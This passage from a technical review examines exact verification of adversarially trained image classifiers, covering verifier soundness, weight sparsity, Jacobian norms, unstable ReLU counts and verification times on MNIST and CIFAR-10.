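A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties. The mathematics behind the leading verifiers is sound, but their code may contain errors, and computers round numbers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that rounding can make a complete verifier's answer wrong.

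Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for counterexamples that address part of the rounding problem. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now run every counterexample in a fixed version of the same software and require the input to meet its limits exactly. They acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer does the calculation. A lower bound of 0.05 on the margin leaves ample room for rounding error, but a bound of $10^{-7}$ in 32-bit arithmetic may be smaller than the error in the scores. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding in its bounds when it runs on a CPU.

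Software bugs are harder to detect, because a false proof looks the same as a correct one unless somebody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* and present a benchmark for catching such errors. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points by a small margin, and used adversarial training to make the networks resist attacks elsewhere in the ball. This planted 206 counterexamples that attacks were unlikely to find, so any proof of robustness for those instances had to be false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the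 best-established verifiers.

A "verified" result is still much stronger evidence than a failed attack, because it covers every point of the ball and can be wrong only because of a bug or a rounding error. An error is less likely when the bound is well above zero and a second verifier with different code agrees. Some methods also produce evidence that can be checked separately. For example, when Marabou closes a case, it can derive a certificate, which is a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. A small separate program could check the certificate without repeating the search.

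## How adversarial training changes weights and activations

Exact verification is faster when a network has many zero weights and few unstable ReLUs, which are on for some allowed images and off for others. The adversarial training loss depends only on the scores at the attacked images, so any zero weights or stable ReLUs are side effects. The effect on the weights is easiest to see in a linear classifier, because its worst-case image has an exact formula.

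### The ℓ1 norm in a linear classifier

Suppose the margin of a two-class classifier is linear in the pixels, $m(x) = w^\top x + b$. The best $\ell_\infty$ attack is again a sign step, which moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. Pixel $i$ then takes away $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the lowest margin in the ball is

$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(x') = m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = m(x) - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

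For $w = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the $\ell_1$ norm is 4.5 and the attack lowers the margin by 0.45. The prediction is robust only if the original margin is larger than that.

The formula is exact unless a pixel reaches pure black or white before it has moved by $\varepsilon$. Most MNIST pixels start black, so an attacker can only brighten them. If such a pixel has a positive weight, brightening it doesn't reduce the margin for this image. For an image of the other class, the margin has the opposite sign, so brightening the same pixel does reduce it.

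If the Euclidean length of the change is limited to $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves along $-w$ and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. With the same weights and $\varepsilon$, the margin falls by 0.32. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives the general rule. If the $\ell_p$ norm of the change is limited to $\varepsilon$, the best attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_{p^*}$ norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$.

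Both attacks penalise large weights, but only the $\ell_\infty$ attack strongly favours setting small ones to zero. Removing the weight of 0.5 reduces the damage from the $\ell_\infty$ attack by 0.05 and the damage from the Euclidean attack by only 0.004. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, each weight adds $\varepsilon$ to the damage per unit of its size, however small it is. Under the Euclidean attack, the damage added by slightly increasing the size of weight $i$ is proportional to $|w_i| / \lVert w \rVert_2$, which approaches zero as the weight does.

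A weight is therefore worth keeping only if its pixel adds more to the margin than the attack can remove. Suppose a pixel's average brightness differs by 0.1 between the two classes, so that each class's average is 0.05 from the midpoint. A weight of size $w$ on this pixel adds $0.05w$ to the average margin, but an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ removes $0.1w$. Adversarial training would tend to drop this pixel, whereas standard training would use it because it carries some information about the class.

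### How the penalty differs from ℓ1 regularisation

Ordinary $\ell_1$ regularisation adds $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ to the training loss, with a fixed $\lambda$, and statisticians have long used it to produce sparse models. Xiao and colleagues call adversarial training of a linear network equivalent to it. That is too strong, because the adversarial penalty sits inside the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy at the worst allowed image is

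$$L = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-m(x) + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\big)$$

If the $\ell_1$ norm rises slightly, this loss rises at a rate of $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the network gives the wrong class under attack. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the example. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Margin under attack | Probability of the wrong class | Effective penalty on the ℓ1 norm |
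|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

An explicit penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$ would be 0.05 in every row. The adversarial penalty comes almost entirely from examples that the network still gets wrong, or nearly wrong, under attack. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) makes a related argument that adversarial training of deeper networks strengthens the influence of unconfident examples with large gradients. Its analysis assumes that the attack doesn't switch any ReLU on or off.

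Once the margin under attack is positive on the training images, the network can lower its loss by scaling up $w$ and $b$. Doubling them doubles both the original margin and the attack's effect on it, so the margin under attack also doubles and the loss falls, even though the $\ell_1$ norm has doubled. Adversarial training therefore favours a margin that is large relative to the $\ell_1$ norm. The ratio $m(x)/\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the smallest change per pixel that reaches the decision boundary, again ignoring the limits at black and white. So adversarial training can concentrate the weight on a few pixels without making the weights small, and gradient descent may leave the other weights close to zero instead of exactly zero.

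### Several layers

In a deeper network, the penalty applies to the combined effect of the layers. A ReLU network is a linear map around an image as long as no unit switches. The map's matrix, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel. Roth and colleagues proved that if the whole ball lies inside one such linear region, training against PGD is equivalent to penalising the size of the Jacobian at each training image. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack that moves any one score as far as possible, that size is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row, which generalises the formula for the linear classifier. The theorem assumes very large attack steps and an attack that maximises the distance between the original and attacked scores, which is similar but not identical to a cross-entropy attack.

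A small Jacobian doesn't require sparse layers. Take a made-up network with two hidden units and the margin

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

At the input (0.5, 0.5) with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both units are on throughout the ball, so the large weights on $x_1$ cancel and the margin is $m = 2x_2$. The margin is 1.0 at the input and at least 0.8 throughout the ball, even though none of the weights is zero.

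The network is robust, but interval bounds can't prove it. They put $h_1$ between 2.4 and 3.6 and $h_2$ between 1.4 and 2.6, which gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin. Linear bound propagation gives the exact minimum, 0.8, because it keeps track of the shared input $x_1$. Adversarial training does not push the network toward a version without the cancelling weights, because both versions respond to attacks in the same way.

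### Inside a robust MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues looked for such changes in the weights by comparing a standardly trained MNIST network with two adversarially trained ones, which differed from each other only in their random initial weights. Both adversarially trained networks had the architecture and the training radius of 0.3 described earlier.

In the first layer, each robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight just rescales the image. Together with its bias and the ReLU, it computes

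$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel $x$. For positive $\alpha$, the output is zero until the pixel reaches $\beta/\alpha$. The first layer thus produces three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

A threshold blocks any change to a pixel that starts and stays below it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the unit turns on at 0.5. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so the output remains exactly zero and the change doesn't reach later layers. The unit does not protect white pixels. Lowering one from 1 to 0.7 lowers the output from 1 to 0.4, which is twice the attacker's change.

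Two thresholds together can block both kinds of change. The difference

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(5x - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(5x - 3)$$

is 0 for pixels up to 0.4 and 1 for pixels from 0.6 upwards. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, no change to a black or white pixel affects it, and both units are stable for such pixels. For a grey pixel at 0.5, both units are unstable and the attacker can produce any output from 0 to 1. This may be one reason why the networks learned several thresholds, though Mądry and colleagues don't report that the second layer combines them this way.

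The second layer was also relatively sparse. Only the parts of its filters applied to the three active channels mattered, and their weights covered a much wider range of values than in the network with standard training. This fits the linear analysis, in which the attack concentrates the weights without necessarily shrinking them. The output weights were similar in all three networks, but the two robust networks had very uneven class biases, in nearly the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily.

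Sparse filters also produce stable units directly. If all of a filter's weights are zero, its pre-activation equals its bias for every image, so none of its units can switch between active and inactive. With 29 of 32 filters unused, about 91% of the units in the first layer are stable at any perturbation radius.

Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. The features may be necessary for robustness at this radius, but they aren't enough. A later layer fitted by standard training can amplify changes that get past the thresholds, such as those to white pixels and to the grey edges of strokes.

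### Do larger networks become sparse too?

Thresholds work on MNIST because its pixels are nearly binary, unlike those of photographs. If the pixel values of a photograph were spread evenly from black to white, about 6% of them would lie within 8/255 of any threshold. A threshold filter would also discard much of the shading that identifies the object. There is therefore no reason to expect a robust CIFAR-10 network to reduce its first layer to a few thresholds.

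There is little published evidence of sparsity outside this one architecture. Xiao and colleagues write that networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method often have many sparse layers, and that they saw similar trends in their own networks, but they give no counts of zero or near-zero weights. Their experiments suggest that the effect is limited. On a small MNIST network, adding an $\ell_1$ penalty to adversarial training reduced the average number of units that the verifier couldn't prove stable from 1,518 to 505. If adversarial training had already removed most of the unnecessary weights, the penalty should have made less difference.

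Xiao and colleagues found that a robust MNIST classifier can lose many weights and ReLUs after training with little change in accuracy. Starting from the network with the $\ell_1$ penalty, they set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. Accuracy on unperturbed images went from 99.00% to 98.99%, and accuracy under PGD from 95.25% to 95.38%. They also replaced ReLUs that were on for fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and ReLUs that were off for fewer than 10% with linear units. The accuracies were then 98.94% and 95.12%. They suspect that most networks have more parameters than they need.

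This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that small networks can fail to learn anything useful when trained against PGD. In their MNIST capacity experiments, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled the size of every layer. Larger networks reached lower loss on attacked images, yet their large network used only three first-layer filters.

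The two results can both be true. A network may need many filters at the start of training so that a few of them develop into useful thresholds, even if the rest end up at zero. Or the extra capacity may matter mostly in the later layers, where the boundary between the classes takes shape. Doubling every layer can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for verification because unused filters take almost no work to verify, while later layers that need their full width may contain many unstable units.

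Xiao and colleagues found that their methods for making networks easier to verify worked less well on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and they suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need a larger number of unstable ReLUs. Large robust networks may also retain unnecessary variation in their activations. If the gain Amini and colleagues got from their operator is real, adversarial training left small fluctuations in the activations that helped the attacker.

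### Smaller gradients

There is better evidence about how adversarial training changes a network's response to its input, including direct comparisons with standard training. The averages that Wang and Zhang found for the squared length of the loss gradient on CIFAR-10 are more informative when split by whether the network classified the image correctly:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
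|---|---|---|
| All | 395 | 3.8 |
| Correctly classified | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Misclassified | 7,400 | 28.9 |

For the network with standard training, the average squared gradient over all images comes mostly from the few it misclassifies. On correctly classified images, its average is about 60 times that of the adversarially trained network, compared with about 100 times on all images.

Confidence distorts these values, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the margin grows. The smallest squared gradient Wang and Zhang found was $3.0 \times 10^{-32}$ in the undefended network and $2.6 \times 10^{-26}$ in the robust one. The undefended network's minimum was smaller because the network was extremely confident about some images, not because it was flatter in any useful sense. A verifier works with the margin, whose gradient doesn't shrink this way. Adversarially trained networks tend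 to be less confident, so comparing margin gradients on correctly classified images would probably show an even larger difference.

Roth and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the loss. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computed the Jacobian of its last hidden layer at 200 test images and their attacked copies. The singular values of this matrix measure how much it magnifies small changes to the image in different directions, and the largest is the greatest possible magnification in Euclidean length. Adversarial training lowered the singular values considerably. The changes that PGD found lay mainly along the directions with the largest singular values, so the training reduced the network's sensitivity in the directions the attack used most.

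They also tested whether the smaller Jacobian accounts for the robustness. They trained one group of networks without adversarial training, using only a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value at each training image. When the penalty was set so that both groups had the same accuracy on unperturbed images, these networks were as robust to PGD as the adversarially trained ones. This supports their theorem and suggests that the smaller Jacobian is a cause of the robustness.

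Another penalty limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix, regardless of the image. It barely changed the Jacobian at the test images and added little robustness. An adversarially trained network responds less strongly to input changes near the data, but its weights needn't be smaller overall. A robustness bound based only on the norms of the weight matrices could therefore fail to reflect much of the improvement. Exact verifiers may detect it because they compute bounds for the ball around each image.

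### Linearity across the ball

A small gradient at the original image is of little use if the gradient grows a short distance away. Roth and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's output with the linear prediction from the Jacobian as they moved away from test images, both in random directions and in directions that PGD found. The adversarially trained network was much closer to linear, and the prediction stayed accurate up to about the training radius, even in the adversarial directions. The Jacobian's largest singular value also stayed low near the image in this network, but rose sharply in the standardly trained one.

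Such results extend further for some shapes of ball than for others. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error of the linear approximation to the loss for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network under standard training and under PGD training. They started with changes that moved every colour value by exactly 8/255, then set varying parts of each change to zero and averaged the results over 512 test images. The largest change per value stayed at 8/255, but the accuracy of the approximation depended strongly on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

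The Euclidean length of a perturbation varies widely within one $\ell_\infty$ ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If all of them change by 8/255, the length is 1.74. If only 1% of them change by that amount, it is 0.17. A network can be almost linear for changes to a few pixels but clearly non-linear at the corners of the ball, where sign-based attacks usually end up. A claim that a robust network is locally linear is therefore useful for verification only if it also holds at the corners.

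Even there, near-linearity doesn't imply that the units are stable. Suppose a hidden unit's pre-activation ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 over the ball, and the unit affects the margin through a weight of 0.01. Switching it on changes the margin by at most 0.001. This barely helps an attack, so adversarial training does little to stop the unit from switching, and the network remains very close to linear. A verifier still has to treat the unit as unstable. The triangle relaxation's error for the unit affects the margin by at most 0.0005, so the verifier may never need to split on it. But many such units make the problem bigger, and their errors can add up.

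### Counts of unstable units

For a unit in the first layer, stability has a simple condition that again involves the $\ell_1$ norm. If no pixel reaches black or white, the pre-activation can change by up to $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ in either direction, so the unit is unstable when

$$|\hat z(x)| < \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Suppose a unit has the weights (3, −1, 0.5) from the earlier example and a pre-activation of 0.42. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the pre-activation can fall by up to 0.45, so the unit is unstable. If training sets the 0.5 weight to zero and adjusts the bias to keep the pre-activation at 0.42, the largest possible fall is 0.40 and the unit is stable. Scaling the weights and the bias down together doesn't affect stability, because the pre-activation and its largest possible fall shrink by the same factor.

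Xiao and colleagues counted the units that their verifier could not prove stable in five adversarially trained networks, each at its own training radius. All five had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. According to Tjeng and colleagues, this architecture has 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST and 6,244 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and radius | Average units not proved stable | Share of all ReLUs | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
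|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 | 5.8% | 98.94% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 | 4.1% | 98.40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 | 3.3% | 97.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 | 5.8% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 | 10.7% | 50.69% |

The number of unstable units falls as the radius grows on MNIST but almost doubles on CIFAR-10. For fixed weights, a larger radius can only increase this number, and Tjeng and colleagues saw it increase in all three networks they tested over a range of radii. The drop on MNIST must therefore come from differences between the networks.

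Thresholds are one possible explanation. Training at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ penalises any unit that responds to a black pixel brightened to 0.3, and a unit whose threshold lies well inside the gap between black and white is stable for nearly all pixels. Thresholds can't have this effect in CIFAR-10 networks. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found more unstable units when the radius was larger and when the classes were closer together, both on CIFAR-10 and on synthetic data made of concentric spheres. Those networks had certified rather than adversarial training, so the comparison is indirect, but the finding agrees with the CIFAR-10 rows.

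The counts by layer complicate the explanation. From the filter sizes, the two convolutional layers of the MNIST network have 3,136 and 1,568 units.

| MNIST radius | First layer (3,136 units) | Second layer (1,568 units) | Third layer (100 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 | 185 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 143 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 83 | 41 |

Most of the drop occurs in the second layer. The first layer shows no steady trend, and in the third layer the count rises with the radius until about two fifths of the units are unsettled. Each row comes from a single network, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training. If the rise in the third layer is real, a larger radius makes the units that process pixels and strokes more stable and the units that combine them into digits less stable.

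### How much of this is due to adversarial training?

Xiao and colleagues trained all five networks with the $\ell_1$ penalty and both kinds of pruning described above, in addition to adversarial training. A pruned ReLU is stable by construction, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, removing rarely switching ReLUs by itself reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 503 to 278. The amount of pruning may also differ between the radii, so even the downward trend on MNIST is uncertain evidence about adversarial training.

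Only one network in their results lacks these additions. It has an average of 1,518 units not proved stable over the first 100 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is 32% of its ReLUs and more than five times the 278 in the table. The lower number mostly reflects the $\ell_1$ penalty and the pruning rather than adversarial training.

The same caution applies to Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. One had the same architecture and radius as Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network, and an average of 546 units that the verifier couldn't prove stable. Another, with 400 ReLUs in two fully connected layers, had an average of 55. Tjeng and colleagues write that adversarial training alone made many more of the second network's units provably stable. But their training details list an $\ell_1$ penalty for both networks, and they didn't include a standardly trained network in the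 comparison. The first network's average of 546 is close to Xiao and colleagues' 505 for adversarial training with an $\ell_1$ penalty and far from their 1,518 without one, so the penalty probably explains much of the stability in both experiments.

In the network with 546 unsettled units, 3,383 other units were always on and 875 were always off. Always-on units aren't necessarily useful. When the $\ell_1$ penalty reduces a filter's weights to zero, the filter gives a constant output, and the verifier counts all its units as always on if its bias is positive.

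Few studies directly compare adversarially trained networks with standardly trained ones. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable units in a standardly trained network, so their results can't show how much adversarial training improves stability, or whether it always does. Roth and colleagues did compare the two, but with random samples instead of proofs. They added uniform noise to CIFAR-10 test images and measured the fraction of units that kept the same state, which was clearly higher after adversarial training. When they started from random points of the input space instead of real images, adversarial training made no difference. This agrees with their other results, in which adversarial training changed the network's behaviour near the data.

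Random noise is a weak test of a unit's stability, because the effects of noise in different pixels mostly cancel, as in the linear example with 784 pixels near the start. If a unit with those weights had a pre-activation of 1, random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel would almost never switch it off, but the worst allowed change would, so a verifier has to treat the unit as unstable. Adversarial training could therefore make units much steadier under noise without making many more of them provably stable.

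Settling the question would require training two networks with the same architecture and data, one normally and one against PGD, both without $\ell_1$ penalties or pruning. The same verifier would then bound every unit in both networks, at the same radius and on the same images. For units whose sign the bounds leave undetermined, running PGD on each one to push its pre-activation across zero would show how many can switch and how many only have loose bounds.

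## Verifying an adversarially trained network as it stands

Xiao and colleagues trained a small MNIST network against PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with no $\ell_1$ penalty and no pruning. The network did well on the usual measures, with 99.17% accuracy on unperturbed test images and 95.04% under 40 steps of PGD. They gave Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier up to an hour for each of the first 100 test images, and it proved the network robust on 19 of them.

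The verifier proved that the network was robust on 19 of the 100 images and not robust on four. It ran out of time on the other 77, so the true robust accuracy on these images could be anywhere from 19% to 96%.

The search took an average of 2,970 seconds per image, mostly because of timeouts. If 77 images used the full 3,600 seconds, the other 23 averaged about 860 seconds. Before each search, the verifier spent an average of 651 seconds computing bounds on the units. At that combined rate, the full test set would take about 420 days on eight CPU cores.

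Adversarial training alone did not make exact verification practical for this network, which had an average of 1,518 unsettled ReLUs. A current GPU verifier would probably prove more than 19 images robust, since such tools can be up to a thousand times faster than the kind of search used here. But if every split doubles the number of cases, a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more splits in the same time.

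### Does adversarial training help at all?

Xiao and colleagues think adversarial training makes a network easier to verify because it makes the weights sparser, though not sparse enough for efficient verification. Liu and colleagues, in a 2025 AAAI paper, hold that it doesn't improve verifiability. The 19% figure can't settle this, because there is no matching figure for a network trained in the standard way.

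Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, compared adversarial and standard training on small convolutional networks. They used MNIST at a radius of 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 0.03, and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at 0.01. PGD raised the error of the adversarially trained networks to 4.66%, 68.08% and 23.63%, respectively. The verifier's upper bound on the error was 100% for both kinds of network on all three datasets, so it proved nothing.

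That verifier is incomplete because it relaxes the equations that connect the layers, so an exact verifier might have proved more. Tjeng and colleagues compared an exact verifier with an earlier version of the same relaxation on a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained adversarially and with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The relaxation could only show that the error was at most 15.41%. The exact verifier reached a definite result for every image, in 3.7 seconds on average, and found an error of 9.74%.

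Dvijotham and colleagues got useful bounds for adversarially trained networks only after switching to smaller fully connected ones and adding an $\ell_1$ penalty. Even then, the bounds were weaker at every time limit than those for networks trained to minimise the same kind of bound. The second group had an advantage, because the verifier uses the quantity their training minimised, but the result is still evidence that plain adversarial training doesn't make this relaxation tight.

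### Binarised networks and the training radius

The best evidence that adversarial training helps comes from a different kind of network, the binarised network, in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. Each hidden unit is then a counting rule, such as "on if at least 4 of these 20 inputs are on". A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, can check such a network without rounding errors.

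Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended a SAT solver to handle these counting rules directly. They trained binarised versions of Xiao and colleagues' small and large convolutional networks against PGD, then verified each at several radii with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The average solving times on MNIST, in milliseconds, were:

| Network | Training radius | Verified at 0.1 | Verified at 0.2 | Verified at 0.3 |
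|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 71.3 |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Large | 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 126.9 |
| Large | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Training at the larger radius made the small network about 120 times faster to verify at a radius of 0.3, and the large one about 33 times faster. Jia and Rinard suggest that a network less sensitive to its input lets the solver learn simpler rules. They also note that stronger adversarial training usually produces more zero weights. But more zero weights can't fully explain the speedup, because the large MNIST network became faster to verify when the training radius rose even though its share of zero weights fell from 91% to 87%.

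The comparison is reasonably fair, because the networks in each pair differ only in their training radius, although each was trained only once. All of these networks also learned a mask that sets weights to zero, and the large ones had a penalty that keeps the thresholds of the counting rules low, so the comparison does not test adversarial training alone. The penalty made far more difference than adversarial training did. Without it, the large MNIST network trained at 0.3 timed out on 26 of 40 images, even with an hour for each, and a version with standard training timed out on 28 of 40, apparently at the easier radius of 0.1.

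The networks also round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61 before using it. A black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 therefore still counts as black. A ReLU network has to learn such a threshold, so the speed-ups may not carry over to ReLU networks.

### Veriphi's comparison on CIFAR-10

*Veriphi* reports the most favourable result for plain adversarial training. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, trained small recursive networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, in three ways: standard training, PGD training, and interval-bound training. Interval-bound training is a form of certified training that computes its loss from interval bounds. The MNIST networks have about 191,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks are of similar size. The verifier tried quick attacks first and then computed bounds with the methods of α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. These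 are the percentages of 512 CIFAR-10 test images that it verified:

| Training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Interval bounds, at 2/255 | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, at 8/255 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |

Deshmukh and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion that PGD training is the better choice for complex datasets, because their interval-bound network almost certainly wasn't well trained. It did no better than the standard network at any radius. Its loss gave the interval bounds a weight of at most one half, and its training radius was a quarter of the PGD network's. The number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 image, which Deshmukh and colleagues blame for the failure, probably doesn't explain it. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a convolutional network with simple interval bounds on slightly cropped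 CIFAR-10 images and verified 27.8% of the test images at a radius of 0.03, almost four times the largest radius in the table.

The other percentages are probably the share of images whose predicted class can't change, whether or not that class is correct. By that measure, a network that gives every image the same class would score 100%. If the percentages were verified accuracy, the small recursive network would have to classify at least 94% of unperturbed images correctly, because verified accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unperturbed images. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report the latter, but 94% is hard to believe, since Mądry and colleagues' far larger network, trained at the same radius of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

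On MNIST, the share of images verified for the PGD network rises from 30% at a radius of 0.01 to 65% at 0.08, and for the interval-bound network from 18% to 78%. The share cannot rise with the radius if the network and images are fixed, because a proof at 0.08 also covers 0.01. The images are a random sample, but with 512 of them, chance accounts for only about four points either way. Either the networks differed between radii or the measurement was faulty.

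The comparison between PGD and standard training is therefore only weak evidence, though the gap on CIFAR-10 is large. In both this comparison and Jia and Rinard's work, a large training radius helped with proofs at smaller radii. Xiao and colleagues and Dvijotham and colleagues verified at the training radius itself, which is harder. Someone who needs proofs at 0.1 could therefore try training at 0.2 or 0.3, but would probably lose some accuracy on unperturbed images. The accuracy of Jia and Rinard's small MNIST network on such images fell from 97.44% to 94.31% when the training radius rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

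### Why a short mean time can mislead

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Fragile images are often quick to refute, so a network with many of them can have a short mean verification time even if its proofs are slow. Suppose two networks have these results on 100 images each, with a limit of 600 seconds:

| | Refuted | Proved | Timed out | Mean time |
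|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80, in 1 s each | 10, in 100 s each | 10 | 71 s |
| Network B | 5, in 1 s each | 75, in 60 s each | 20 | 165 s |

Network A's mean time is less than half of network B's, but the verifier completes far fewer proofs for A, and they take longer. Among the images that the verifier didn't refute, half timed out for A and about a fifth for B. The means also depend on the time limit. If the limit were 1,200 seconds and no further images were settled, the means would rise to 131 seconds for A and 285 seconds for B.

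Jia and Rinard's speed-ups don't come from this effect. At a radius of 0.3, the small network trained at 0.3 was faster to verify than the one trained at 0.1, and it was also proven robust on more of the test images (66.42% against 25.45%).

The three outcomes are easier to interpret separately. For the networks discussed so far, the percentages are:

| Network and verification radius | Limit | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
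|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, plain adversarial training, MNIST, 0.1 (100 images) | 3,600 s | 19 | 4 | 77 |
| Tjeng and colleagues, convolutional with ℓ1 penalty, MNIST, 0.1 | 1,200 s | 92.79 | 4.21 | 3.00 |
| Tjeng and colleagues, fully connected with ℓ1 penalty, MNIST, 0.1 | 1,200 s | 90.26 | 9.74 | 0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ1 penalty and pruning, MNIST, 0.3 | 120 s | 77.99 | 16.17 | 5.84 |
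| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ1 penalty and pruning, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 120 s | 7.09 | 66.54 | 26.37 |
| Jia and Rinard, large binarised without threshold penalty, MNIST, 0.3 (40 images) | 3,600 s | 5 | 30 | 65 |

"Refuted" here includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. For the CIFAR-10 network, these make up 49.31% of the test set, so the verifier found adversarial examples for only 17.23%. A good report would list misclassified images separately and give the median time for proofs and for refutations. It would also state the hardware and whether the times include computing the bounds. Xiao and colleagues list the bound computation separately. For their CIFAR-10 network, it took 73 seconds per image, and the search took 83 seconds on average.

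Even the number of unstable units doesn't fully predict how long verification takes. Xiao and colleagues found that some searches with few unstable units still took a long time, and they couldn't say which other properties of a network make the problem hard.

### Using exact verification to test the attack

An exact verifier can also show how many adversarial examples an attack misses. Xiao and colleagues ran 40-step PGD and the verifier on their five networks with the $\ell_1$ penalty and pruning. The percentages below are for the full test sets, and the verifier's upper bound is the share of images it didn't refute.

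| Dataset and radius | Accuracy under PGD | Verifier's upper bound | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12 | 94.45 | 91.58 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14 | 90.71 | 86.45 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.64 | 83.83 | 77.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.58 | 50.23 | 45.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.28 | 33.46 | 7.09 |

On MNIST at 0.3, the true robust accuracy is between 77.99% and 83.83%. PGD overestimates it by at least 7.8 percentage points, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 781 images. At 0.1, PGD's estimate and the verifier's upper bound differ by only 0.67 points.

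A stronger attack would close part of the gap at 0.3. Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by about four points. PGD may miss so many examples because of thresholds like the ones in that network, since units that are off have a zero gradient.

On the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, by contrast, PGD found more adversarial examples than the verifier, which ran out of time on 26% of the images. PGD with 40 steps can find adversarial examples for at least 218 of those images. The best upper bound on robust accuracy is therefore the 31.28% obtained with PGD, and counting an image as refuted when either method succeeds might lower it.

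Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found an adversarial example for every image where PGD found one, so its results show exactly which images PGD missed among those the verifier settled. The table leaves out images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Each test set has 10,000 images.

| Network (MNIST) | Verification radius | Images with an adversarial example | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
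|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 325 | 11 | 3% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 572 | 71 | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
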